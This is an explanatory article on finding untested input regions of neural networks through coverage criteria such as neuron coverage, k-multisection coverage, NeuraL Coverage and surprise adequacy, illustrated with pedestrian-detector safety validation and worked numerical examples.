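# Finding Untested Input Space from Low-Activity Regions of a Neural Network

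## Neural network activations, test data and the idea of coverage

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers that a training procedure fits to example data, not from rules that programmers write. To check a network, engineers run it on a test set, a collection of inputs with known right answers that they keep apart from the training examples. A test set can hold hundreds of thousands of inputs and still leave parts of the network almost unused. Some engineers therefore record activity inside the network during the tests and look for the parts that the tests hardly reached. They treat these parts as a sign of untested inputs and aim new tests at them. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) traces the earliest research of this kind to 2017 and reviews 89 papers from then until April 2025.

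### How an input becomes a point

A network consists of simple computing units, or neurons, which stand in layers. Each unit takes the numbers that the previous layer put out, multiplies each of them by a weight, and adds up the products together with a constant, the bias. It then passes the sum through a fixed function. One of the most common is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves a positive sum as it is and turns a negative one into zero. A unit with incoming numbers v₁, v₂ and so on computes

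u = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

and puts out max(0, u). That output is the unit's activation for the given input. Engineers say that a unit fires, or is active, when its activation exceeds a threshold, often zero.

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) includes an example network small enough to work through by hand. Its input is a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂), each between 0 and 1. The next layer has three units with zero bias, and their weighted sums are 4x₁ + x₂, −2x₂ and x₂ − x₁. For the input (0, 1), the sums are 1, −2 and 1, so the activations after the ReLU are (1, 0, 1). For the input (1, 0), the activations are (4, 0, 0).

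Each of these triples is a point in a three-dimensional space with one axis per unit, called the layer's activation space. Every input maps to exactly one point, although several inputs may share a point. Similarly, a layer with 4,000 units has an activation space with 4,000 axes, and a test set of 10,000 images becomes at most 10,000 points in it. Much of the space around these points is empty, and the practical problem is to work out which empty regions matter for testing.

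### What safety validation has to show

A pedestrian detector, for example, is a network that draws a box around each person in images from a car's camera. Whether the car brakes depends on those boxes.

The automotive standard ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise without any part failing, such as when a detector misses a person. Its aim is the absence of unreasonable risk. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies the standard's process to a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs in a simulator. The paper describes verification as testing the system against known hazardous scenarios, and validation as searching for unknown ones. Validation must end with an estimate of how likely the car is to meet a hazardous scenario that the search did not find.

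Average accuracy on a test set is a poor basis for that estimate. Safety engineers commonly treat risk as how often a situation occurs (exposure) multiplied by how much harm follows if the system gets it wrong (severity). An average ignores severity, and it reflects exposure only as well as the test set does. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, note that standard metrics give a distant object the same weight as a near one, and that wheelchair users are usually rarer in road data than people on foot. If a test set shows 10,000 pedestrians, 20 of them in wheelchairs, a detector that misses only those 20 still detects 99.8 percent of the pedestrians.

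Measurements on real detectors show the same effect in a milder form. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities and found a bias against people in side view, the view a car's camera typically has of someone crossing the road. The detector with the fewest misses overall missed 8.1 percent of pedestrians at a confidence threshold of 0.5. Its miss rate was 9.6 percentage points higher for people whose right knee was hidden than for those whose right knee was visible. The researchers could compute a separate miss rate for side views because these made up 31 percent of the data, but a test set that barely contains a group cannot give a meaningful rate for it.

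To decide what a test set should contain, engineers need a description of the system's intended use. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which a system is meant to work. For the detector, it might be city streets at speeds up to 50 km/h, by day and night, in rain but not snow. A wheelchair user crossing on a wet night is inside this domain, while a skier is outside it. The ODD does not specify how often the situations inside it occur.

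The operational profile supplies the frequencies: it gives the probabilities with which different inputs occur in real use. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, build a reliability measure on it for classifiers, the probability λ that the network misclassifies the next random input:

λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx

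Here Op is the profile, and I(x) equals 1 if the network gets input x wrong and 0 otherwise. The integral adds up the profile over all the inputs the network gets wrong. If wheelchair users on wet nights make up one input in 100,000 and the network fails on all of them, those failures add only 0.00001 to λ. Whether that is tolerable depends on how severe the failures are, which the formula does not include.

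Neither description is easy to turn into data. An ODD describes roads and weather in words, but the network receives pixels. No text can list every arrangement of pixels that a wet street produces. Abrecht and colleagues conclude that a gap will always remain between the sampled data and the domain, and that analysing it is an important part of safety engineering. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), formal methods of mathematical proof do not currently scale to large networks, so verification has to rely on testing, including tests of how well the data cover the operational domain. The same study warns that machine-learning methods tend to favour common cases and make more mistakes in unusual ones. One would therefore expect more mistakes in the thinly sampled parts of the domain, where the test set also provides the least evidence.

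### Code coverage and its transfer to neurons

In ordinary software, code coverage is a simple way to find what the tests left out. It is the share of a program's lines that at least one test executes. Suppose a braking program contains the instruction "if the obstacle is closer than 10 metres, apply the brakes". If every test puts the obstacle at 50 metres, the line that applies the brakes never runs, so the tests cannot reveal a mistake in it. A line that the tests do execute can still contain a mistake. For example, a line that divides one number by another may run correctly a thousand times and fail when the divisor is zero.

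Besides lines, programmers also count branches or whole paths through the program. Each choice is a coverage criterion, a rule that defines which regions to count and when a test has reached one. Coverage is the share of those regions that at least one test input reaches.

Counting executed lines of code is useless for testing a neural network, because nearly the same few lines of arithmetic run for every input. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this in *DeepXplore* on fifteen networks, including image classifiers, steering networks and malware detectors. Ten randomly chosen test inputs were enough to execute every line of code in all of them. The researchers then counted a unit as covered if its output, scaled from 0 to 1 within its layer, exceeded 0.75 for at least one input, and called the share of covered units neuron coverage. The same ten inputs covered at most 33 percent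 of the units in any network, and between 0.3 and 1.5 percent in three large image classifiers.

They compare a unit in a network to a statement in a program, since each transforms the results of earlier ones. Training puts the network's logic into its units and their weights, so they argue that coverage should be measured over units instead of lines of code. They illustrate the danger of low coverage with a network that sorts pictures into cars and faces, in which one unit responds to noses and another to the colour red. Random photographs hardly ever show a red nose, so if that combination led the network to label a clown as a car, ordinary testing would be unlikely to reveal the error.

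The example is a good one, but full neuron coverage would not ensure that the clown is tested, since a picture of a red car and a picture of an ordinary face would together cover both units. The analogy with code coverage is also loose because a line of code either runs or does not, while every unit computes a value for every input, and the tester sets a threshold for which values count as active.

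There is some evidence that the units an input activates reflect what it contains. In a digit-recognition network with 268 units, Pei and colleagues found that a typical image activated about 84. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active units on average, compared with 46 for two images of different digits. This suggests that inputs of a new kind tend to activate a somewhat different set of units, though the network was small and the task easy.

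Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) applied neuron coverage to networks that steer cars, using a tool named DeepTest. They assumed that a network behaves alike on inputs with similar neuron coverage, so a tester need try only one input from each such group, or equivalence class. That is a much stronger assumption than anything in the digit experiment. Under it, testers can use coverage to decide when to stop testing a class, whereas programmers use code coverage mainly to find what they haven't yet tested. Tian and colleagues also cautioned that inputs that raise coverage may be of little use if they are unlikely to occur in the real world, so they restricted their tool to changes such as rain, fog, blur and brightness.

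### Two senses of low activity

"Low activity" can describe a unit that seldom fires. It can also describe a region of activation space or input space that few test inputs reach, whatever the size of the activations there. The two often occur together, but a tester needs to respond to them differently.

In the toy network, the unit with the sum −2x₂ never fires because x₂ is never negative, so its inactivity doesn't indicate a gap in the tests. The unit with the sum 4x₁ + x₂ fires for every input except (0, 0), and its activation can reach 5. If x₁ never exceeds 0.2 in a test set, this unit still fires, and neuron coverage with a threshold of zero counts it as covered. But its activation never exceeds 1.8, which leaves nearly two thirds of its range untested.

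The same thing can happen in the pedestrian detector. Suppose one unit responds to upright human outlines and fires on every test image that shows a person, with activations between 3 and 7. A child half hidden behind a parked car at dusk might produce an activation of 0.8. The unit still fires, but no test has shown what the rest of the network does with a signal that weak. Conversely, suppose a unit responds to wheelchairs and is inactive on 99 images out of 100. If the test set includes several thousand wheelchair users at all distances and in all lighting, the engineers have still tested that unit's range well.

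A low-activity region is one that the test data reach rarely or never. It may be a band of one unit's values, a cluster of similar points or a combination of conditions such as "night, rain, wheelchair". Testers call such a region a gap when they consider it a possible hole in the testing. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) records that neuron coverage considered only whether each unit was on or off, but that its first extensions examined levels of activation and extreme values. More recently, *Fuzzing the brain* (2025), a study of networks that control the electrical stimulation of nerves, compares eleven measures and separates the coverage of neurons from the diversity of the inputs and of the features that a network extracts from them.

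### From a gap to a risk

A gap by itself is a fact about a test set and a network. To turn it into a statement about safety, an engineer has to reason through several steps:

1. Few or no test inputs produced activations in a certain region.
2. Hence there is a kind of input that the tests did not try.
3. Hence the network may fail on inputs of that kind without anyone having noticed.
4. Hence the system carries a risk in operation that the test results do not show.

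For the detector, an empty band between 0 and 3 in one unit's activations might reveal that the tests lack half-hidden pedestrians at dusk. Whether that gap matters depends on whether the detector would miss a child in those conditions, and on how likely the car is to meet such a child on the road. According to Guo and colleagues, most of this research assumes that exploring a network's behaviour more widely makes errors more likely to surface. In ordinary software, a line that was never executed is certainly untested, but in a neural network each of these inferences can be wrong, and evidence for one does not establish the next.

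Finding no gaps in neuron coverage does not establish safety. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) raises the possibility that a test set reaches high neuron coverage because it shares the biases of the training set. If neither set contains a wheelchair user at night, for example, training may not have produced a unit whose inactivity would reveal the omission.

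## Counting which neuron states the tests reach

To turn activations into a list of gaps, an engineer has to divide them into regions and record which regions the tests reach. The simplest divisions use single units or small groups of units. The work takes five steps:

1. Choose the layers to observe, and decide what counts as one unit in them.
2. Run the training data through the network and record each unit's activations.
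3. Fix the regions, for example by taking each unit's lowest and highest training activation and cutting the range between them into equal sections.
4. Run the test set and mark every region that an input reaches.
5. List the regions that stay unmarked, and those that only one or two inputs reach.

In image networks, the engineer must choose what to count as a unit. A filter, which is a small pattern detector, slides across the picture and outputs one activation at each position, so a unit can be either one position or the whole filter. Guo and colleagues describe a criterion that counts a filter as active when more than half of its activations are positive.

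Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) introduced the use of training ranges in *DeepGauge*. They reason that the training data shape what each unit does, so the range of values a unit takes on those data represents its main function, and values outside that range are corner cases. A full distribution for every unit would be more informative, but they thought it would take too much computation, so they kept only each unit's minimum and maximum. A range of 0 to 10 therefore doesn't show whether 5 was common in training or never occurred.

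The last step requires counting how many tests reach each region, as well as marking which regions are reached. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) present DNNCov, a tool that records these counts. They argue that testing a unit only once may not be enough to expose a weakness.

### Values of single units

Suppose a layer has three units. On the training data, the activations of unit A ran from 0 to 4, those of B from 0 to 2 and those of C from 0 to 10. Five test inputs produce these activations:

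| Test | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 9 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 8 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0 | 7 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 0.1 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0 | 6 |

Let φ(x, n) be the activation of unit n on input x, T the test set and N the set of observed units, with bars for the number of members in a set. Neuron coverage at threshold t is then

NC(T) = |{n in N : φ(x, n) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|

At threshold 0, all three units count as on in at least one test (B only in tests 2 and 4), so coverage is 100 percent. At threshold 0.25, no test turns B on, so coverage drops to 2/3, revealing a gap in the tests.

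K-multisection neuron coverage also exposes untested parts of a unit's range, by dividing each training range into k equal sections:

KMNC(T, k) = (sections reached, added up over all units) / (k × |N|)

With k = 4, each section is 1 wide for A, 0.5 for B and 2.5 for C. The five tests reach three sections of A, one of B and two of C, or 6 of 12. They miss A's section between 2 and 3, B's sections above 0.5 and C's sections below 5. If B responded to wheelchairs, this would suggest that no test shows a wheelchair clearly. If C responded to upright human outlines, no test would contain a person with a faint outline.

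Two further criteria concern values outside the training range. Let U be the number of units that exceed their training maximum on at least one test, and L the number that fall below their training minimum. Neuron boundary coverage and strong neuron activation coverage are

NBC(T) = (U + L) / (2 × |N|)

SNAC(T) = U / |N|

Both are zero in the example. They expose a lack of test inputs that drive a unit outside the range seen in training. Some of these gaps are impossible to fill. A ReLU unit whose training minimum is 0 can never go lower, so if A, B and C are ReLU units, three of the six boundary regions are unreachable and boundary coverage cannot exceed 50 percent.

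A low score on these two criteria is also normal. Usman and colleagues take it as a sign that the test data closely resemble the training data, as most makers of test sets intend. Ma and colleagues found that 13.5 percent of the units in a small network, LeNet-4, exceeded their training maximum when tested on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. When they raised each maximum by one standard deviation of the unit's outputs, the figure fell to 0.7 percent, so most of these units had exceeded their maximum only slightly.

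Several later criteria in the survey by Guo and colleagues narrow or refine the count. Critical neuron coverage considers only units that respond strongly to a large part of the training data. Timed neuron coverage, for controllers that run continuously, counts units that stay active for a set duration. Neuron activation coverage (2024) estimates how common each of a unit's values is on familiar data, on the assumption that rare values accompany errors on unfamiliar inputs. This criterion comes closest to the idea of a low-activity region because it distinguishes rare values from common ones inside the training range.

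### Combinations of units

The criteria above treat each unit separately, so they cannot reveal a missing combination such as Pei and colleagues' red nose. Layer-level criteria measure several units together.

Top-k neuron coverage is the share of units that rank among the k most active in their layer on at least one input:

TKNC(T, k) = |{n in N : n is among the k most active units of its layer for some x in T}| / |N|

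In the example, C has the highest activation on all five tests, so top-1 coverage is 1/3. A always has the second highest, so top-2 coverage is 2/3. The criterion identifies units that are never among the most active in their layer, but C's wide range gives it an advantage here, because A can have the highest activation only when C stays below 4.

Ma and colleagues also counted distinct top-k patterns, where a pattern is the combination of the k most active units in each layer. On 5,000 photographs, two large image classifiers, VGG-19 and ResNet-50, each produced 4,999 patterns even with k = 1. Almost every photograph had its own pattern, so the count reflects little more than the number of photographs.

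Pairwise coverage asks whether each pair of units has shown all four combinations of on and off. For n units it is

PC(T) = (on/off combinations reached) / (4 × n(n − 1)/2)

It is a form of t-way coverage, which counts the on/off combinations reached within groups of t units. At threshold 0.25 in the example, B is always off, C is always on, and A is off only in test 3. The tests therefore reach two combinations for A and B, two for A and C, and one for B and C, for a total of 5 out of 12. They would score 0 out of 3 on a stricter version that counts a pair only when all four of its combinations have occurred.

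The complete list of gaps for the example is as follows.

| Criterion | Reached | Gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | 3 of 3 | None |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.25 | 2 of 3 | B on |
| Four sections per unit | 6 of 12 | A 2–3; B 0.5–1, 1–1.5 and 1.5–2; C 0–2.5 and 2.5–5 |
| Neuron boundary | 0 of 6 | A above 4, B above 2, C above 10; each unit below 0 |
| Strong activation | 0 of 3 | A above 4, B above 2, C above 10 |
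| Top-1 | 1 of 3 | A leading, B leading |
| Pairwise, threshold 0.25 | 5 of 12 | A on with B on; A off with B on; A on with C off; A off with C off; B on with C on; B on with C off; B off with C off |

All seven pairwise gaps involve B being on or C being off, and neither ever happens in the tests, so the gaps add no new information. Pairwise coverage adds something only when each state occurs in the tests but the combination does not, as with the red nose. Three more inputs would fill all seven gaps, for instance one with all units on, one with only B on and one with only A on, if such inputs exist.

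### Effects of one unit on the next layer

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is a demanding criterion that NASA developed and that aviation guidance prescribes for the most critical software. Suppose a program brakes when the system is switched on and either the obstacle is near or the driver presses the pedal. For each of these three conditions, the tester must find two tests that differ only in that condition and lead to different decisions. Four well-chosen tests out of the eight possible combinations are enough.

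*Testing Deep Neural Networks* carries the idea over by treating the units of one layer as conditions and each unit of the next layer as a decision. In the strictest variant, sign-sign coverage, two inputs cover a pair of units (i, j) if unit i switches between on and off, no other unit in its layer switches, and unit j in the next layer switches too. The score is

SS(T) = (pairs that some two inputs in T cover) / (all pairs of units in adjacent layers)

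In the toy network from the previous section, for example, one unit in the next layer has the sum −v₁ + 4v₂ + 9v₃, where v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the activations of the three units before it. The input (0.2, 0.4) gives activations (1.2, 0, 0.2) and a sum of 0.6. The input (0.25, 0.2) gives activations (1.2, 0, 0) and a sum of −1.2. Of the three earlier units, only the third changes state between these inputs, switching off, and the next-layer unit also switches off, so the two inputs cover the pair formed by these two units.

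A unit can also switch when no unit in the previous layer does. The inputs (0, 1) and (0.2, 0.3) give activations (1, 0, 1) and (1.1, 0, 0.1). None of these units switches, but the next unit does, because its sum falls from 8 to −0.2. Value-sign coverage counts such cases. Sign-value coverage requires one earlier unit to switch and the later unit to change by a large amount without switching, and value-value coverage requires a large change with no switch in either layer. The tester decides what counts as large. The paper used factors of 2 and 5 for the later unit and describes these choices as experimental.

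A gap under these criteria is a connection whose effect no two tests have isolated. Ordinary test sets leave many such gaps. Usman and colleagues applied the criteria to whole filters instead of single units and found that the standard digit test set reached 44 percent sign-sign coverage on LeNet-4 and 6 percent on the smaller LeNet-1. Value-value coverage was 67 percent on LeNet-4 and 100 percent on LeNet-1. Low sign-sign scores are expected because two natural images usually differ in the on/off state of many units at once. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* reached 87 to 100 percent coverage on ten small networks, but only by constructing input pairs for the purpose.

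### How the number of regions grows

A finer criterion exposes more specific gaps, and it also produces far more of them. For a layer of n units, the numbers are:

| Criterion | Regions | With n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron, strong activation, top-k | n | 1,000 |
| Neuron boundary | 2n | 2,000 |
| k-multisection, k = 1,000 | kn | 1 million |
| Sign-sign, between two layers of n units | n² | 1 million |
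| Pairwise on/off | 2n(n − 1) | about 2 million |
| Three-way on/off | 4n(n − 1)(n − 2)/3 | about 1.3 billion |
| Every on/off pattern of the layer | 2ⁿ | about 10³⁰¹ |

No test set can cover every combination in the last row, so a gap there means very little by itself. The three-way combinations are easier to cover than their number suggests, because each input covers one combination for every group of three units, about 166 million at once. Still, the list of missing combinations can be far too long to inspect. For sign-sign coverage, *Testing Deep Neural Networks* proposes keeping only the ten strongest incoming connections of each unit, which would cut the million pairs in the table to 10,000. In its experiments on small networks, the shorter list gave similar coverage.

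The size of the test set also limits some scores. Each input lands in at most one section per unit, so m inputs can reach at most m/k of a unit's k sections. Ma and colleagues tested the two large classifiers with 5,000 photographs and 10,000 sections per unit, so coverage could not exceed 50 percent. They measured 13.5 percent on VGG-19 and 22.8 percent on ResNet-50.

They then added 5,000 adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes computed to mislead the network. Coverage rose to about 19 percent on VGG-19 and 29 percent on ResNet-50, and they took such increases as a sign that higher coverage may make defects easier to detect. But adding these examples doubled both the number of images and the ceiling on coverage, so an unknown part of the rise may come simply from having more images.

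### Why plain neuron coverage fills up early

Neuron coverage at a low threshold has the opposite problem, because a few dozen images can bring it close to its final value. If a unit turns on for a share p of all images, the chance that it stays off for m independent images is (1 − p)ᵐ. A unit that turns on for one image in ten has about a 0.5 percent chance of staying off for 50 images. In the digit network from the previous section, a typical image activated 84 of 268 units, or about 31 percent. A unit that turns on for 31 percent of images has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of staying off for two dozen images.

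After those first images, the only units not yet activated are those that activate very rarely or never. Thousands more images barely change the score, even if they include kinds of input missing from the first few dozen.

*Testing Deep Neural Networks* reports that a few inputs from the training set can achieve 100 percent neuron coverage. Usman and colleagues tracked several coverage criteria on LeNet-5 as they added test images. Neuron coverage reached its maximum within the first 10 percent of the test set, while the multisection and boundary scores kept rising. In another experiment, they gave a digit network 800 images of a single, randomly chosen digit. Neuron coverage at threshold 0 was 100 percent, so it could not reveal that the other nine digits were missing. Multisection coverage was highest when the images included all ten digits.

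The score settles at a lower level when the threshold is higher. On LeNet-1, the full set of 10,000 digit images gave 100 percent at threshold 0 and 24 percent at 0.75. Raising the threshold makes the list of gaps longer, but it doesn't show whether any image could push the remaining units past 0.75.

### A score for the whole layer: NeuraL Coverage

The criteria so far divide continuous activations at thresholds the tester picks, and most ignore how units vary together. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2023) object to both in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*. They list eight requirements for a better criterion, including that it use the continuous values, describe the correlations within a layer and need no settings. Their own criterion, NeuraL Coverage (NLC), measures how widely a layer's activations spread.

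The spread of one unit is its variance, the average squared distance of its activations from their mean. For two units i and j, the covariance is

cov(i, j) = average of (vᵢ − mean of vᵢ)(vⱼ − mean of vⱼ)

It is positive when the two activations tend to rise together and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls. The covariance of a unit with itself is its variance. For a layer of m units, the score is

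NLC(layer) = (1/m²) × the sum of |cov(i, j)| over all i and j

and the score for the network is the sum over its layers.

For the five tests on A, B and C, the variances are about 1.07, 0.006 and 1.64, and the covariance of A and C is 0.79. Together with the two small covariances that involve B, these give the layer a score of 0.50. Unlike multisection coverage, this score would change if each unit kept its five values but the values occurred in different combinations across the tests. This is an advantage because the way units vary together is part of what the network computes.

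A coverage criterion should be monotonic, meaning that extra tests never reduce it, but variance can fall when tests are added. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) centre their critique, *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, on this problem. Suppose two tests give a unit the activations +10 and −10, so the mean is 0 and the variance is 100. Adding two tests with activations +5 and −5 lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5, even though the larger test set includes every test in the smaller one.

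Yuan and colleagues noticed the problem and addressed it by updating the score only when a new input raises it. This makes the result depend on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come first, the score reaches 100 and the other two inputs are dropped. If +5 and −5 come first, the score reaches 25 and then rises to a final value of 62.5, which is 37.5 percent lower than 100.

Kim and colleagues measured the effect of test order by shuffling two standard image test sets 20 times each and computing NLC on three networks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the lowest score was between 0.8 and 4.2 percent below the highest. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the difference was between 7.5 and 10.42 percent. These differences are moderate, but two engineers with the same network and the same tests should get the same coverage.

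A worse consequence for anyone looking for gaps is that NLC can fall when a test fills one. Suppose a sixth test of the three-unit layer produces (1, 1.8, 8). It is the first to drive B into its top section, so multisection coverage rises from 6 to 7 of 12. But the layer's NLC falls from 0.50 to 0.46, because the new values of A and C lie close to their means. Under the update rule, the engineer would discard this test.

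Kim and colleagues found two further weaknesses. Adding up absolute covariances can give the same total for quite different structures. For example, a layer in which unit 1 varies with unit 2 and unit 2 with unit 3 can have the same total as a layer in which only units 1 and 3 vary together. The last layer also contributed over 89 percent of the total in every case they examined, so the network's score hardly reflected the other layers.

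They suggest the determinant of the covariance matrix as a better summary, since it measures the volume that the activations occupy, but concede that it would not fix the basic faults. The determinant is also zero if a single unit never varies, however well the tests exercise the rest of the layer.

For finding gaps, NLC's most important fault is that it has no upper limit. Listing gaps requires a fixed set of regions, each marked as reached or not. NLC has no such set, so a score of 0.50 doesn't mean the tests covered half of anything, and it doesn't identify gaps such as B above 0.5 or C below 5. The score also depends on the arbitrary scale of the activations. In a ReLU network, doubling all of a hidden layer's activations and halving the weights that follow leaves every output unchanged but multiplies that layer's score by four. Multisection coverage would stay the same because the training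 ranges would also double.

Yuan and colleagues deliberately set no maximum for NLC and advise developers to raise the score as far as they can. Kim and colleagues agree that NLC can still be useful for guiding automatic test generation, but they dispute how Yuan and colleagues compared it with other criteria. They leave open whether a continuous measure could be both monotonic and independent of order. A simple candidate is the distance between a unit's lowest and highest test activation, which can only grow. For A this distance would be 2.9 out of 4, which would not reveal the gap between 2 and 3. Distance-based measures usually avoid the difficulty by dividing the distances into intervals, which again means counting regions.

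### Choosing the settings and checking the list

Counting regions therefore remains the way to list gaps, but it always requires choosing settings, and these affect the result. Using one test set on ResNet20, a network for small colour pictures, Usman and colleagues found that neuron coverage fell from 99 percent at a threshold of 0.5 to 14 percent at 0.75. The share of regions that were gaps rose from about 1 percent with ten sections per unit to 29 percent with a thousand.

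Percentages are a poor way to compare settings, because two settings can have the same score but different gaps. In the three-unit example, lowering the pairwise threshold from 0.25 to 0 again gives 5 of 12. But now B is sometimes on and A is never off, and only five of the seven gaps appear on both lists. Comparing lists of the gaps, with each gap written as an interval or a combination, is safer. The next table compares these lists for different numbers of sections, counting a value on a boundary in the upper section.

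| Sections per unit | Reached | Gaps in A | Gaps in B | Gaps in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 of 6 | None | 1–2 | 0–5 |
| 4 | 6 of 12 | 2–3 | 0.5–2 | 0–5 |
| 5 | 6 of 15 | 1.6–2.4, 3.2–4 | 0.4–2 | 0–6 |
| 8 | 9 of 24 | 1–1.5, 2–3, 3.5–4 | 0.25–2 | 0–5 |

B above 1 and C below 5 are gaps under all four settings, so an engineer can pursue them with some confidence. The gap in A disappears with two sections and shifts with five. With eight, some of A's gaps are so narrow that one more test could easily land in them.

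If every unit has a threshold of 0.25, B must reach an eighth of its training range to pass it, but C only a fortieth. Setting the threshold as a fraction of each unit's own range avoids this. Scaling activations within the layer on each input, as Pei and colleagues did, also makes each unit's value depend on the others. A's raw activation exceeds 0.75 on three of the five tests, but its scaled activation never exceeds 0.32 because C's activations are so large.

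A single unusual training image can stretch a neuron's range misleadingly. If one had given C an activation of 40, C's four sections would each be 10 wide. All five tests would fall into the lowest section, and three quarters of C's range would appear untested. To check for this, one can recompute the list without the lowest and highest 0.1 percent of training activations.

Kim and colleagues recommend reporting coverage separately for each layer, even though one test set may then score higher than another on some layers and lower on others. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* found that pairs of units were harder to cover in deeper layers, which an overall average would hide.

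Coverage also depends on whether the output layer is counted. Ma and colleagues counted 52 units in LeNet-1, while the percentages that Usman and colleagues report fit a count of 42, which leaves out the ten output units. On the same digit test set, Ma and colleagues found boundary coverage of 43.3 percent, and Usman and colleagues found 0.87 percent. The output units can account for fewer than half of the boundary regions that Ma and colleagues' tests reached, so most of the difference must come from the trained networks or the software. A gap list describes one trained copy of a network, so an engineer who retrains the network has to make a new list.

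Software can also depart from the definition. Top-k coverage, as defined, cannot fall as k grows, yet in the results of Usman and colleagues it falls from 82 percent at k = 10 to 3 percent at k = 1,000 on LeNet-4, so their program must be computing something else under that name. Running a tool on a three-unit example with known answers can quickly catch such discrepancies.

Finally, the training records help to distinguish real omissions from gaps that arise by chance. If 0.1 percent of training images fall into a region, about ten of 10,000 test images from the same source should fall there too, and the chance that none does is about 1 in 22,000. An empty region would therefore suggest that the test set differs from the training data, although among a million regions of that size, about 45 would be empty by chance. If only one training image in 100,000 falls into the region, 10,000 test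 images will miss it about nine times out of ten, and its being empty reflects little more than the size of the test set.

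## Finding thinly tested regions in feature space and in the operating conditions

Each gap in the previous section involves one or two units. But a person in a wheelchair changes the activations of many units at once, and an engineer can't tell from a list of empty value ranges what kind of image to collect. Testers therefore also look for thinly tested regions on a larger scale. They can compare an input's whole activation pattern with the patterns from training. They can also divide the inputs by features that a second program learns from them, without using the tested network. Or they can start from the operational design domain and check which combinations of named conditions, such as "night, rain, wheelchair", appear in the tests.

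### Surprise adequacy

Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, measure how much an input's activations differ from those that the network produced on its training data. They call this difference the input's surprise. They expect networks to make more errors on unfamiliar inputs, so they want a test set to contain every degree of surprise, from the familiar to the very strange. Their procedure has five steps:

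1. Choose a layer, run the training data through the network, and store each input's activations as a list of numbers, its activation trace.
2. Run a test input and record its trace.
3. Compute a surprise score by comparing the new trace with the stored ones.
4. Set an upper limit for the score and cut the scale from zero to that limit into equal buckets.
5. Mark each bucket that a test input falls into, and list the empty ones as gaps.

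There are three common ways to compute the score. The likelihood form estimates how densely the stored traces surround the new one. It places a small smooth hill K on each stored trace and averages the heights of all the hills at the new trace a(x):

f(x) = (1/m) × the sum of K(a(x) − a(xᵢ)) over the m training inputs

LSA(x) = −log f(x)

When fewer stored traces lie nearby, f is lower and the surprise is higher. For a classifier, Kim, Feldt and Yoo use only the training inputs that the network assigns to the same class as x. They also restrict the calculation to one layer and drop units that hardly vary, because including every unit loses too much numerical precision.

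The distance-ratio form uses two distances. Let p be the nearest stored trace of the same class as x, and q the trace of any other class that lies nearest to p. Then

DSA(x) = (distance from a(x) to p) / (distance from p to q)

This form requires classes, so it does not suit a network that outputs a steering angle.

A variant from 2020 uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a trace lies from the mean training trace μ relative to the usual spread in that direction:

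MD(x) = √((a(x) − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (a(x) − μ))

Here S is the matrix of the units' variances and covariances. If the units do not vary together, the formula amounts to dividing each unit's squared deviation by its variance, adding the results and taking the square root.

A layer with two units shows how the three forms differ. Suppose four training images that the network labels "person" have the traces (0, 2), (4, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 3), and one background image has the trace (8, 2). The mean of the person traces is (2, 2), and the variances are 2 for the first unit and 0.5 for the second. Three test images that the network also labels "person" then receive these scores, with bell-shaped hills of width 1 for the likelihood:

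| Test trace | Likelihood form | Distance ratio | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2.83 | 0.16 | 0 |
| (5, 2) | 3.70 | 0.25 | 2.12 |
| (2, 5) | 5.20 | 0.33 | 4.24 |

The last two traces lie equally far from the mean, but (2, 5) is more surprising because the second unit usually varies less. The Mahalanobis distance gives (2, 2) zero surprise, although no training trace lies there. The distance depends only on the mean and covariance of the class, so it can't reveal a gap in the training traces around the mean.

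If we divide distance ratios up to 0.4 into four buckets, the three images fall into all but the lowest bucket, so surprise coverage is 75 percent. The empty bucket is for images that closely resemble the training data.

This score's main weakness for finding gaps is that it reduces the whole activation space to one scale. The traces (2, 3.5) and (5, 2) have the same Mahalanobis distance, so a test image at (5, 2) fills the bucket for both, even though images at the two points may show quite different things. A test set could therefore lack half-hidden children without leaving their bucket empty, because images of wheelchair users at night have the same surprise score and fill it. An empty bucket shows how unusual the missing inputs are, but not in what way.

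The upper limit is also a matter of judgement, because an input can be arbitrarily surprising yet irrelevant, like a traffic sign shown to an animal classifier. Kim, Feldt and Yoo set the limits by hand. For the likelihood form, they chose 2,000 for a digit network, 100 for a network that classifies small colour pictures and 5 for one of two steering networks. With 1,000 buckets, the standard digit test set covered 29.5 percent of the likelihood scale and 46 percent of the distance-ratio scale. If they had doubled a limit, inputs below the old limit could have covered at most half of the buckets.

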